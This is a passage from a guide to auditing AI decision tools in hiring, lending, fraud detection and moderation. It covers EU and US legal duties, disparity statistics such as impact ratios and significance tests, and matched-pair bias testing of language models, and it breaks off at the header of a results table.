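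The European Commission has published draft guidelines on these categories. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the draft, a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision (Angene, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, 2026). For credit, the classification depends on whether the service is essential. Mortgages and bank accounts count as essential, but premium credit cards do not (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). Two models in the same bank that make nearly the same calculations could therefore fall into different categories.

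Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, check that the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it introduces such a system at work.

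An employer can take on heavier duties when its recruiters use a general chatbot to rank applicants. If a deployer changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes the deployer its "provider", roughly the Act's term for a vendor, with the vendor's obligations for testing and documentation. The original vendor must normally help, but the amended article releases it from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The employer could then owe technical documentation it has no means of writing.

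Article 27 requires some deployers to write a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores borrowers must write one, but a private employer that ranks applicants usually need not. Deployers must describe the process, how long and how often they will use the system, who it will affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. A good map of where the system's outputs affect people already contains much of this. Under the July amendment, deployers can also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing.

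**The right to an explanation.** Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if the decision is not fully automated. A person whom the decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The high-risk rules for recruitment and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 probably has no practical effect before December 2027 either. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not start until then.

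The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New copies of the same type and model share the exemption. A product built on a language model could lose the exemption if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. Auditors should therefore record the date of first sale and every later change of model.

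**Sensitive data.** An auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to compare results between ethnic groups, but the GDPR severely restricts the use of such data. The same restrictions apply to data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act originally let only the vendors of high-risk systems use these sensitive data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, already in force, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to vendors and deployers of other AI systems.

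The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must pseudonymise the data it uses, control and document access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. No other party may receive or access the data, so an outside auditor may have to write the analysis and let the employer's staff run it. The Parliament and Council also stated that the permission creates no duty for deployers to look for bias.

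### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Until December 2027, the GDPR is the main EU law on automated decisions about applicants and borrowers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

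The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected an argument that companies selling scores had been able to make for years, that only the bank made the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data and how it had used them, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

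The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau that calculated it would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision.

The Court's reasoning could also apply to a vendor that ranks job applicants, if employers rarely depart from the ranking. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies when the output is a paragraph of prose, since the Court was considering a probability. In either case, an auditor needs evidence of how often the human's decision differs from the output.

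A person whom Article 22 protects can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court said this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data, and that providing a formula is not enough. Many language models cannot reliably produce such an explanation, which is a good reason not to let one decide alone.

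The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the current text amounts to a general ban with exceptions, and the proposal would abandon that approach. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a March 2026 compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The July amendment to the AI Act is a separate law and did not change Article 22. The GDPR proposal may have changed since March, so its current status is worth checking.

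### Four US states

Since 1 January 2026, **Illinois** has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, whatever the employer intended, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. The details depend on unfinished rules, and the state postponed the rulemaking in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The draft rules, as reported in the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), would require employers to give notice when AI influences or facilitates an employment decision, including through targeted job adverts, to put the notice to candidates in the job posting, and to keep records for four years.

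**Connecticut's** SB 5, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, imposes lighter duties. Employers must tell applicants and employees that they have deployed a tool, and disclose its name, its purpose, the data it analyses and the sources of those data. They need not give notice where the use of the tool would be obvious to a reasonable person. They also need not audit for bias or give reasons for a rejection. Using such a tool is not a defence to a discrimination claim, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested it for bias.

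**California** has two sets of rules. One is its civil rights regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply existing employment discrimination law to any automated system that makes or facilitates a decision about a job. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence in a dispute.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. These businesses must explain the system before using it, answer requests about how it produced a particular result, and either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They must also assess the risks of the processing.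 Zweifel-Keegan notes that the opt-out and appeal duty does not apply to a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided that the tool works and does not discriminate unlawfully. An employer can hardly rely on that exception without testing the tool. The rules have a narrower reach in lending because California's privacy act exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

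**Colorado** passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, dropped compulsory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions by organisations of any size in employment, lending, housing and several other fields. It excludes advertising, fraud prevention and content moderation.

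Deployers in Colorado must tell people that a covered tool will be used before it influences a decision about them. If the result is adverse, deployers have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it, and to explain how to get more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. The person can ask for help correcting false data and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Deployers must keep records for three years. Vendors must warn deployers of material updates, which should help prevent rented models from changing without notice.

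Auditors should also read the contract between vendor and deployer. Colorado voids clauses that make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, though it protects a vendor whose customer misused the tool.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

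### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Illinois adopted its test of discriminatory effect in 2024, and the federal government began abandoning its own the following year. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and rules based on disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal complaints of job discrimination, then moved to close complaints that alleged only disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

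This matters more for language models than for most employment practices. Vendors rarely instruct a model to reject women, so intent is hard to prove, and a gap in outcomes between groups may be the only evidence available.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal law on job discrimination in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue employers under it, as well as vendors, as one has in *Mobley v. Workday*. State laws like Illinois's also remain in force, although the federal government opposes some state regulation of AI. Colorado lawmakers replaced their 2024 law partly because of the administration's efforts to override state AI laws, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). An employer that stopped measuring impact ratios in 2025 became less likely to face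 action from a federal agency, but its risk of liability to applicants barely changed.

### Whether the delays are justified

The EU chose to wait because the technical standards that tell vendors how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The Parliament and Council argued that starting anyway would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. Business groups make a similar argument in Colorado, where the final rules may appear only days before the law takes effect. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months after publication, or for staged dates. The attorney general has made only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

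The argument against delay is that models are already sorting applicants and borrowers. If résumé summaries led a hypothetical bank to wrongly reject 100 people a month, the total over the EU's sixteen-month delay would be 1,600, though nobody knows how many of those errors the EU AI Act would have prevented. The Act's exemption for older systems also rewards vendors for releasing products before the deadline. In Colorado, consumer groups want stronger rules, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that submitted comments with two others in October.

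Late standards are a good reason to give vendors more time, because a vendor cannot easily prove that a system is accurate enough until a standard defines the required accuracy. They are a weaker reason to delay deployers' duties, because an employer can tell applicants that a model ranked them, keep the logs and train a reviewer without a technical standard. The EU could have started those duties on time, and deployers can adopt them now.

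### Duties at four common decision points

Colorado's duties and those under California's privacy rules start on 1 January 2027, Connecticut's on 1 October 2027, and the AI Act's on 2 December 2027. All other duties in the table below already apply. "Article 22" means the duty applies only if the decision is solely automated and significant. The bank's fraud flag, which deserved the earliest check, is among the points with the least legal coverage.

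| Duty | Résumé ranking | Credit score | Fraud flag that freezes an account | Removed post or suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is in use | AI Act, Article 22, Illinois, Connecticut, Colorado, California privacy rules | AI Act, Article 22, Colorado | Article 22 | Article 22, Digital Services Act |
| Impact assessment | GDPR; California privacy rules; AI Act for public bodies and services | AI Act, GDPR | GDPR, if the risk is high | GDPR, if the risk is high; Digital Services Act for the largest platforms |
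| Testing for bias | AI Act, but the duty is the vendor's; New York City requires a bias audit | AI Act, but the duty is the vendor's | No specific duty in these laws | No specific duty in these laws |
| Explanation of an adverse outcome | AI Act, Article 22, Colorado, California privacy rules | AI Act, Article 22, Colorado (a federal adverse action notice can suffice) | Article 22 | Article 22; statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act |
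| Human review | AI Act (oversight during use); on request under Article 22 and in Colorado; opt-out or appeal in California, with exceptions | AI Act (oversight during use); on request under Article 22 and in Colorado | On request under Article 22, unless a law authorises the freeze with other safeguards | On request under Article 22; complaints under the Digital Services Act |
| Record-keeping | AI Act, six months; Colorado, three years; California civil rights rules, four years | AI Act, six months; Colorado, three years | GDPR, enough to show compliance | GDPR, enough to show compliance |

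## Measuring disparities in real decisions

Once a map shows which decisions a model affects, an auditor can check whether those decisions have favoured some groups over others. This requires a log of finished cases. The auditor chooses which cases to count, identifies each person's group, compares the groups' success rates, works out whether chance could explain the gap, and then looks for a legitimate reason for it.

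### Choosing what to count

The population should include everyone who could have received the favourable result at the step under test, in a fixed period and under one version of the model. If the vendor replaced the model in June, the cases before and after the change need separate analyses. Counting people is usually better than counting applications, because someone who sends the same résumé to ten jobs and gets the same low score each time adds little more evidence than someone who applies once.

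Applicants who drop out are harder to classify. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) *Questions & Answers* on hiring procedures, an applicant who withdraws no longer counts in the calculation, though an employer may have to justify requirements that discourage one group more than others. Software that marks an application "withdrawn" after a week without a reply could therefore improve an employer's figures. The auditor should calculate disparities with and without these applicants.

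An audit should measure the outcome that affects people in practice. If a recruiter reads only the top 40 of 300 ranked applications, the favourable outcome is a place in the top 40. For scoring tools, New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires a calculation based on how many applicants score above the median.

Writing these choices down before seeing any results also helps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most flattering figures.

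### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable result. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978 and which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

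In this invented example, two model steps screen 2,000 applicants.

| Step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 480 of 1,200 pass (40%) | 264 of 800 pass (33%) | 0.825 |
| Second step | 240 of 480 pass (50%) | 112 of 264 pass (42.4%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 112 of 800 (14%) | 0.70 |

Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it because impact ratios multiply from one step to the next. At group A's rate, 160 people from group B would have got through the process, 48 more than did. Three steps with a ratio of 0.90 each would give an overall ratio of 0.73. If different vendors supply the steps, each vendor can truthfully report a passing ratio even though the employer's whole process fails.

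The Guidelines therefore start with the whole process, and agencies usually examine the separate steps only if the whole shows adverse impact. An auditor should check the steps anyway, because a later step can offset an earlier one in the totals without helping the people the earlier step wrongly removed. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

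The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The EEOC would treat this as adverse impact. Content moderation has the same problem because nearly every post stays up. If a platform removes 2% of one group's posts and 1% of another's, the ratio of posts left up is 0.99. When adverse outcomes are rare, the auditor should compare their rates too.

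### Testing for chance

Even a fair process will produce some gap between groups. The usual check is a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. It first pools both groups to get an overall selection rate, here 352 of 2,000, or 0.176. Then:

z = (0.20 − 0.14) / √(0.176 × 0.824 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)) = 0.06 / 0.0174 ≈ 3.45

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its z is above 1.96, which means a fair process would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For a z of 3.45, it would do so about 0.06% of the time.

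With a tenth of the applicants and nearly the same rates, 24 of 120 people in group A succeed and 11 of 80 in group B. The z-statistic falls to about 1.1, and a fair process would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The impact ratio barely changes because it measures the size of the gap, regardless of the number of people. The four-fifths rule also raises many false alarms at this sample size. If both groups had the same 17.6% chance of success, one group's impact ratio would still fall below 0.80 nearly half the time.

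In one of the EEOC's own examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the hiring rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for white applicants. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without further evidence. The Guidelines allow them to look at a longer period instead.

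A significance test can catch gaps that the four-fifths rule misses. In the worked example, z is 3.17 at the first step and 1.98 at the second, so both gaps are statistically significant even though both ratios are above 0.80. But in a very large log, almost any gap is statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 19.8% give a z of about 3.5 and a ratio of 0.99. The Guidelines address this by counting a gap that passes the four-fifths rule only if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

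Auditors who run many tests should also expect false alarms. An employer that makes 200 comparisons across jobs, groups and steps will get about ten results that are significant at the 5% level even if its process is fair. Auditors should retest a surprising result on new cases before anyone acts on it.

### When group membership is unknown

Many deployers do not know which group each person belongs to. The simplest remedy is a voluntary question on a form that neither the recruiter nor the model sees. The Guidelines already call on US employers to keep records by race and sex. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the EEOC estimates that this recordkeeping covers 887,869 employers and about 1.85 billion job applications a year.

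But applicants can decline to give their race or sex, and those who expect discrimination may be more likely to. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 bias audits published under New York City's law and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated each group's lowest possible pass rate by assuming that everyone who gave no answer belonged to the group and failed, and its highest by assuming that they all belonged to it and passed. Within these limits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as those who answered.

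An auditor with the full log can narrow the range, because the log shows how many of the applicants who did not state their group got through. Suppose the worked example had another 200 applicants of unknown group, one in eleven of the total, and 34 of them got through. If those 34 were all in group A and the other 166 in group B, the impact ratio would be 0.52, a severe gap. If the 34 were in group B and the 166 in group A, the ratio would be 1.00, which means no gap.

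**Estimates from surname and address.** US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so they often estimate it. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname in the census, then adjusts for the applicant's address. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are in group B and 40% are in group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.1% of the country's group B and 0.3% of its group A. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for B and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A. The estimated probability that the applicant is in group B is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.12), or one in three.

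Mistakes in these estimates usually shrink the measured gap. If the method classifies 80% of each group correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to who succeeds, the true impact ratio of 0.70 in the worked example is measured as 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Mistakes can also exaggerate the gap. For example, members of group B who live in mixed neighbourhoods may be more likely both to succeed and to be labelled as group A, so the members correctly labelled as group B are less successful than the group as a whole. To find out which is happening, the auditor can ask a random sample of people for their actual group and check the estimates separately for those who succeeded and those who failed.

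The method works poorly for people who took a spouse's surname, and it cannot estimate disability. Estimates good enough for a group average will still be wrong about many individuals, so nobody should use them to decide individual cases.

Applicants can give details such as their race to a **trusted third party** under a random code, while the employer sends that party the outcome for each code. The third party returns only totals. It should withhold totals for very small groups, since a table showing that the only Pacific Islander applicant failed identifies that person. The employer never holds data on anyone's race, so recruiters can't see it. In the EU, the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for finding bias does not cover this arrangement, so an organisation there would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

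### Looking for a legitimate explanation

A gap that chance cannot explain may still have a lawful cause. To find it, the auditor compares people who are alike in the ways that matter for the job or the loan. Suppose the job in the worked example requires a nursing licence, which 600 applicants in group A and 280 in group B hold, and only licence holders got through. Among licence holders, 240 of 600 in group A and 112 of 280 in group B got through. Both rates are 40%, so the licence accounts for the whole gap. The auditor still has to check that the job needs the licence and that the software read everyone's licence correctly.

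Some comparisons make a gap disappear without explaining it. If the auditor compares only applicants with the same model score, the groups will probably succeed at similar rates, because the gap came from differences in the scores. Adjusting for a proxy such as postcode has the same effect. A factor should count as an explanation only if evidence from outside the model shows that it predicts good work or repayment. For a lender, a record of missed payments will usually qualify.

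The Code of Federal Regulations lists the kinds of evidence an employer can offer, such as data linking test results to job performance or proof that the test reflects the content of the job. It adds that evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify a ranking. This matters for language models when they rank applicants, because a study showing that high scorers make better employees than low scorers does not show that the 40th applicant is better than the 41st. Where two procedures are about equally valid, the Guidelines call for the one with less adverse impact. Lenders can apply the same principle by searching for less discriminatory models.

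### Where averages mislead

**Combined groups.** Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and 30, 20, 20 and 30 of them succeed, respectively. The success rate is 25% for each race and each sex, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both 1.0. But the impact ratio for white women and Black men is 0.67. The EEOC does not require employers to make this comparison because it considers a neutral and objective procedure unlikely to harm a subgroup without harming a larger group. That assumption is weak for a language model, which can infer both race and sex from a first name.

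New York City's law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the published audits often had no impact ratio for Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Combining several years of data is better than dropping small groups. Brookings also advises auditors to check which records the company excluded and which categories it merged before the analysis.

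When a vendor combines data from every employer that uses its tool, the pooled results can hide a disparity at one employer. In an invented example, a large employer selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 from group B. A small one selects 60 of 200 from group A and 24 of 200 from group B. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.40, but the pooled selection rates are nearly equal, at 21.7% for group A and 22% for group B. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and the law allowed an audit to contain none. Combining regions or job types within one company can hide disparities in the same way.

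**People who never applied.** An application log omits people who never saw the advert or gave up on the form. The auditor can compare the applicants with qualified people in the area. Under the Guidelines, a selection-rate ratio above 0.80 can still amount to adverse impact if the employer discouraged one group from applying. The Guidelines also recognise the opposite problem, where a recruitment drive aimed at women, for example, may attract many applicants with less experience than usual and so lower women's selection rate even though more of them get jobs.

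To measure how often a model rejects suitable people, an auditor needs to know how the rejected applicants would have done, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, a model can look highly accurate on accepted cases while turning away good borrowers from one group.

The most direct way to learn how rejected cases would have turned out is to accept a few at random. If a bank has refused 300 people in group B, lends small sums to a random 50 of them and 40 repay, it can estimate that about 80% of the 300 would have repaid, give or take 11 percentage points. This costs money and may put some borrowers into debt they cannot manage. A cheaper option is to check whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those who found another lender were probably more likely to repay than the rest. An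 employer can have an experienced recruiter read a random sample of rejected résumés without seeing the scores. This tests whether the applicants deserved an interview, but not how well they would have done the job.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

An auditor who solves these problems can compare groups in three ways. Selection rates measure how often members of each group succeed. Error rates measure how often the model rejects suitable people or passes unsuitable ones. Calibration measures whether a result means the same thing for each group, for instance whether people who pass are equally likely to be suitable.

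In general, the three cannot all be equal at once. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 are suitable in group A but 20 in group B. The model passes 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are suitable. The table shows three ways the model could treat group B.

| What is equal | People passed in group B | What is unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 16 suitable, 16 unsuitable | 50% of group A passes and 32% of group B; a pass is correct 80% of the time in A and 50% in B |
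| Calibration | 16 suitable, 4 unsuitable | 50% of group A passes and 20% of group B; the model passes 20% of unsuitable people in A and 5% in B |
| Selection rates | 20 suitable, 30 unsuitable | A pass is correct 80% of the time in A and 40% in B; the model passes 20% of unsuitable people in A and 37.5% in B |

The conflict disappears only if both groups contain the same share of suitable people, so a better model would not remove it. Let *b* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable people whom the model passes and *f* the share of unsuitable people whom it passes. The share of passes that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, this share must differ between the groups unless *f* is zero. A perfect model has an *f* of zero, but it would still pass 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

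The figures of 50 and 20 may also be unreliable. Figures like these usually come from past records, such as managers' ratings. If managers underrated people in group B, the true shares may be closer together.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure according to the harm. For a fraud flag that freezes accounts, the most important measure is the share of innocent customers it flags in each group. Calibration matters more for a credit score that sets interest rates, since a miscalibrated one can charge a whole group more than its risk justifies. In hiring, auditors can start with selection rates, as US disparate-impact law does. A vendor that reports only one measure may have chosen the one that showed no disparity.

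### The dispute over the four-fifths rule

There are strong statistical objections to treating the four-fifths rule as a verdict on discrimination. It ignores sample size, it gives different answers for selection rates and rejection rates, and an employer with a ratio of 0.81 can claim to have passed. The EEOC replies that the rule is meant to direct investigators to serious gaps and was never a legal definition of discrimination. It did not rely mainly on significance tests because they often miss large, real differences when an employer makes few hires. The reply is convincing on the arithmetic, and an auditor can avoid most of the problem by reporting the ratio alongside the z value and the number of people affected.

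The newer objection is constitutional. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful because they threaten employers with liability for unequal results regardless of intent. The Office argues that nearly every hiring process affects some group more than another, so employers will start making decisions by race to protect themselves. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

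Calling the rule a mere trigger only partly answers this objection, because under the Guidelines a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it or can otherwise justify it. But an employer can respond by checking whether the tool works, which doesn't require hiring anyone by race. New Haven discarded the results of a finished exam because of who had passed, whereas repairing software that misreads some applicants' licences corrects an error and applies to everyone. The employer should record that error as its reason for the repair, since the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

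A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that the Justice Department's opinion did not change the statute or the regulations, so rejected applicants can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools.

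In July the EEOC announced plans to rescind the Guidelines and their record-keeping rules, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), so an auditor should check their current status. Seyfarth notes that the record-keeping rules and the EEOC's annual reporting requirement have been employers' legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. An employer that stops collecting these data could still face a disparate-impact claim years later, and would have only estimates from surnames and addresses to show whether its model treated people fairly.

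## Testing a model with matched applications

A matched-pair test uses two applications that differ in only one cue, such as the applicant's name. It can therefore show whether the model reacted to the applicant's group or to something else in the application, whereas a log of past decisions can show only that one group did worse. The auditor invents the applicants, so the test needs no data on any real person's race or sex.

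### From fictitious applicants to language models

Social scientists developed the method to test employers. In early versions, trained actors went to interviews in pairs, but two people never match in every respect, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) instead sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They assigned names at random, so the same résumé sometimes carried a White-sounding name and sometimes an African American one. Only the name could therefore explain a difference in results. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

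For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, with four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap differed greatly between companies, and the researchers could confidently identify 23 that discriminated against Black applicants. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

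Language models are easier to test with matched applications than employers are. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so field researchers send different résumés and assign the names at random so that the other differences average out. A model that handles each request separately has no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can submit the same résumé thousands of times, changing only the name.

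### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses a cue to the applicant's group, such as a name, and checks that it conveys that group. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to find first names that were much more common in one group, asked 30 people in Chicago about each name, and dropped the names that people did not link to the expected race. An auditor testing a model can ask the model to identify the group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* gave each résumé a name, pronouns and a line about memberships, then asked four models to identify the applicant's group. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American ones. If a model treats Native American and White versions alike, it may have failed to detect the cue.

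Names also suggest more than race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how models interpreted its names and found that the social class a model inferred tracked race. A gap in how a model treats two names is therefore a reaction to everything the names suggest.

An audit's result can change with the cue used to signal a person's demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Three separate lists of first names gave almost identical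 results, so testing more names is no substitute for testing a second kind of cue. The best cues are those found in real files, such as a graduation year on a résumé, a neighbourhood in a mortgage file or an identity term in a post.

Matched applications must be identical except for the cue. The male and female résumés in *Before a Human Reads the Name* differed in their adjectives as well as their names, and all five models estimated higher salaries for the men. To separate the two causes, the researchers swapped the names and adjectives independently in 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. The researchers also used a program to compare the versions and reject any difference outside the cues, an easy precaution for any audit.

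That precaution matters most when a language model writes the test résumés, because it may change the qualifications too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written largely by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, proposes checking for this by comparing how well the original and each version match the job. But it calculates the match with the same score that it uses to look for bias, so the check couldn't distinguish a biased ranking model from a careless rewrite. Two of its other precautions are sound. It includes unqualified applicants, because a test that only looked for qualified people losing out would miss a system that raises everyone's score in one group. If a language model scores the résumés, it recommends using a different one to write them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style.

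The prompt, settings and output format should match those of the live system. If recruiters see a ranked list, the test should produce ranked lists. The test should use the employer's own job adverts, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of an advert can trigger bias. Even then, the test covers only the model, and testing the full screening system means including the software around the model.

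Finally, the auditor should send some applications twice without changing anything. If 4% of these unchanged pairs get different answers, a 5% rate of different answers among pairs with different names is mostly noise.

### Counting the pairs that split

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

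Most pairs got the same answer twice and carry no information about a gap. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that split. If the name makes no difference, each side should win about half of these, as in a series of coin tosses. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-coded name did. Then:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

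For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so:

χ² = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here it is 186. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A two-proportion test, which ignores the pairing, would give a z of about 8 for the same data, compared with 13.6 (the square root of 186) for McNemar's test. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it cancels out differences between applicants.

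Gao and colleagues describe the 2.12-point gap as larger than the gap among real employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate for real employers was 2.1 points, practically the same as the model's gap. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants, so the impact ratio was about 0.98, even though applicants with Black-coded names got about a quarter more rejections.

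The table shows five of the 14 models. A negative gap favours Black-coded names.

| Model | Only the White-coded name got a yes | Only the Black-coded name got a yes | Gap in points | χ² | Pairs that split |
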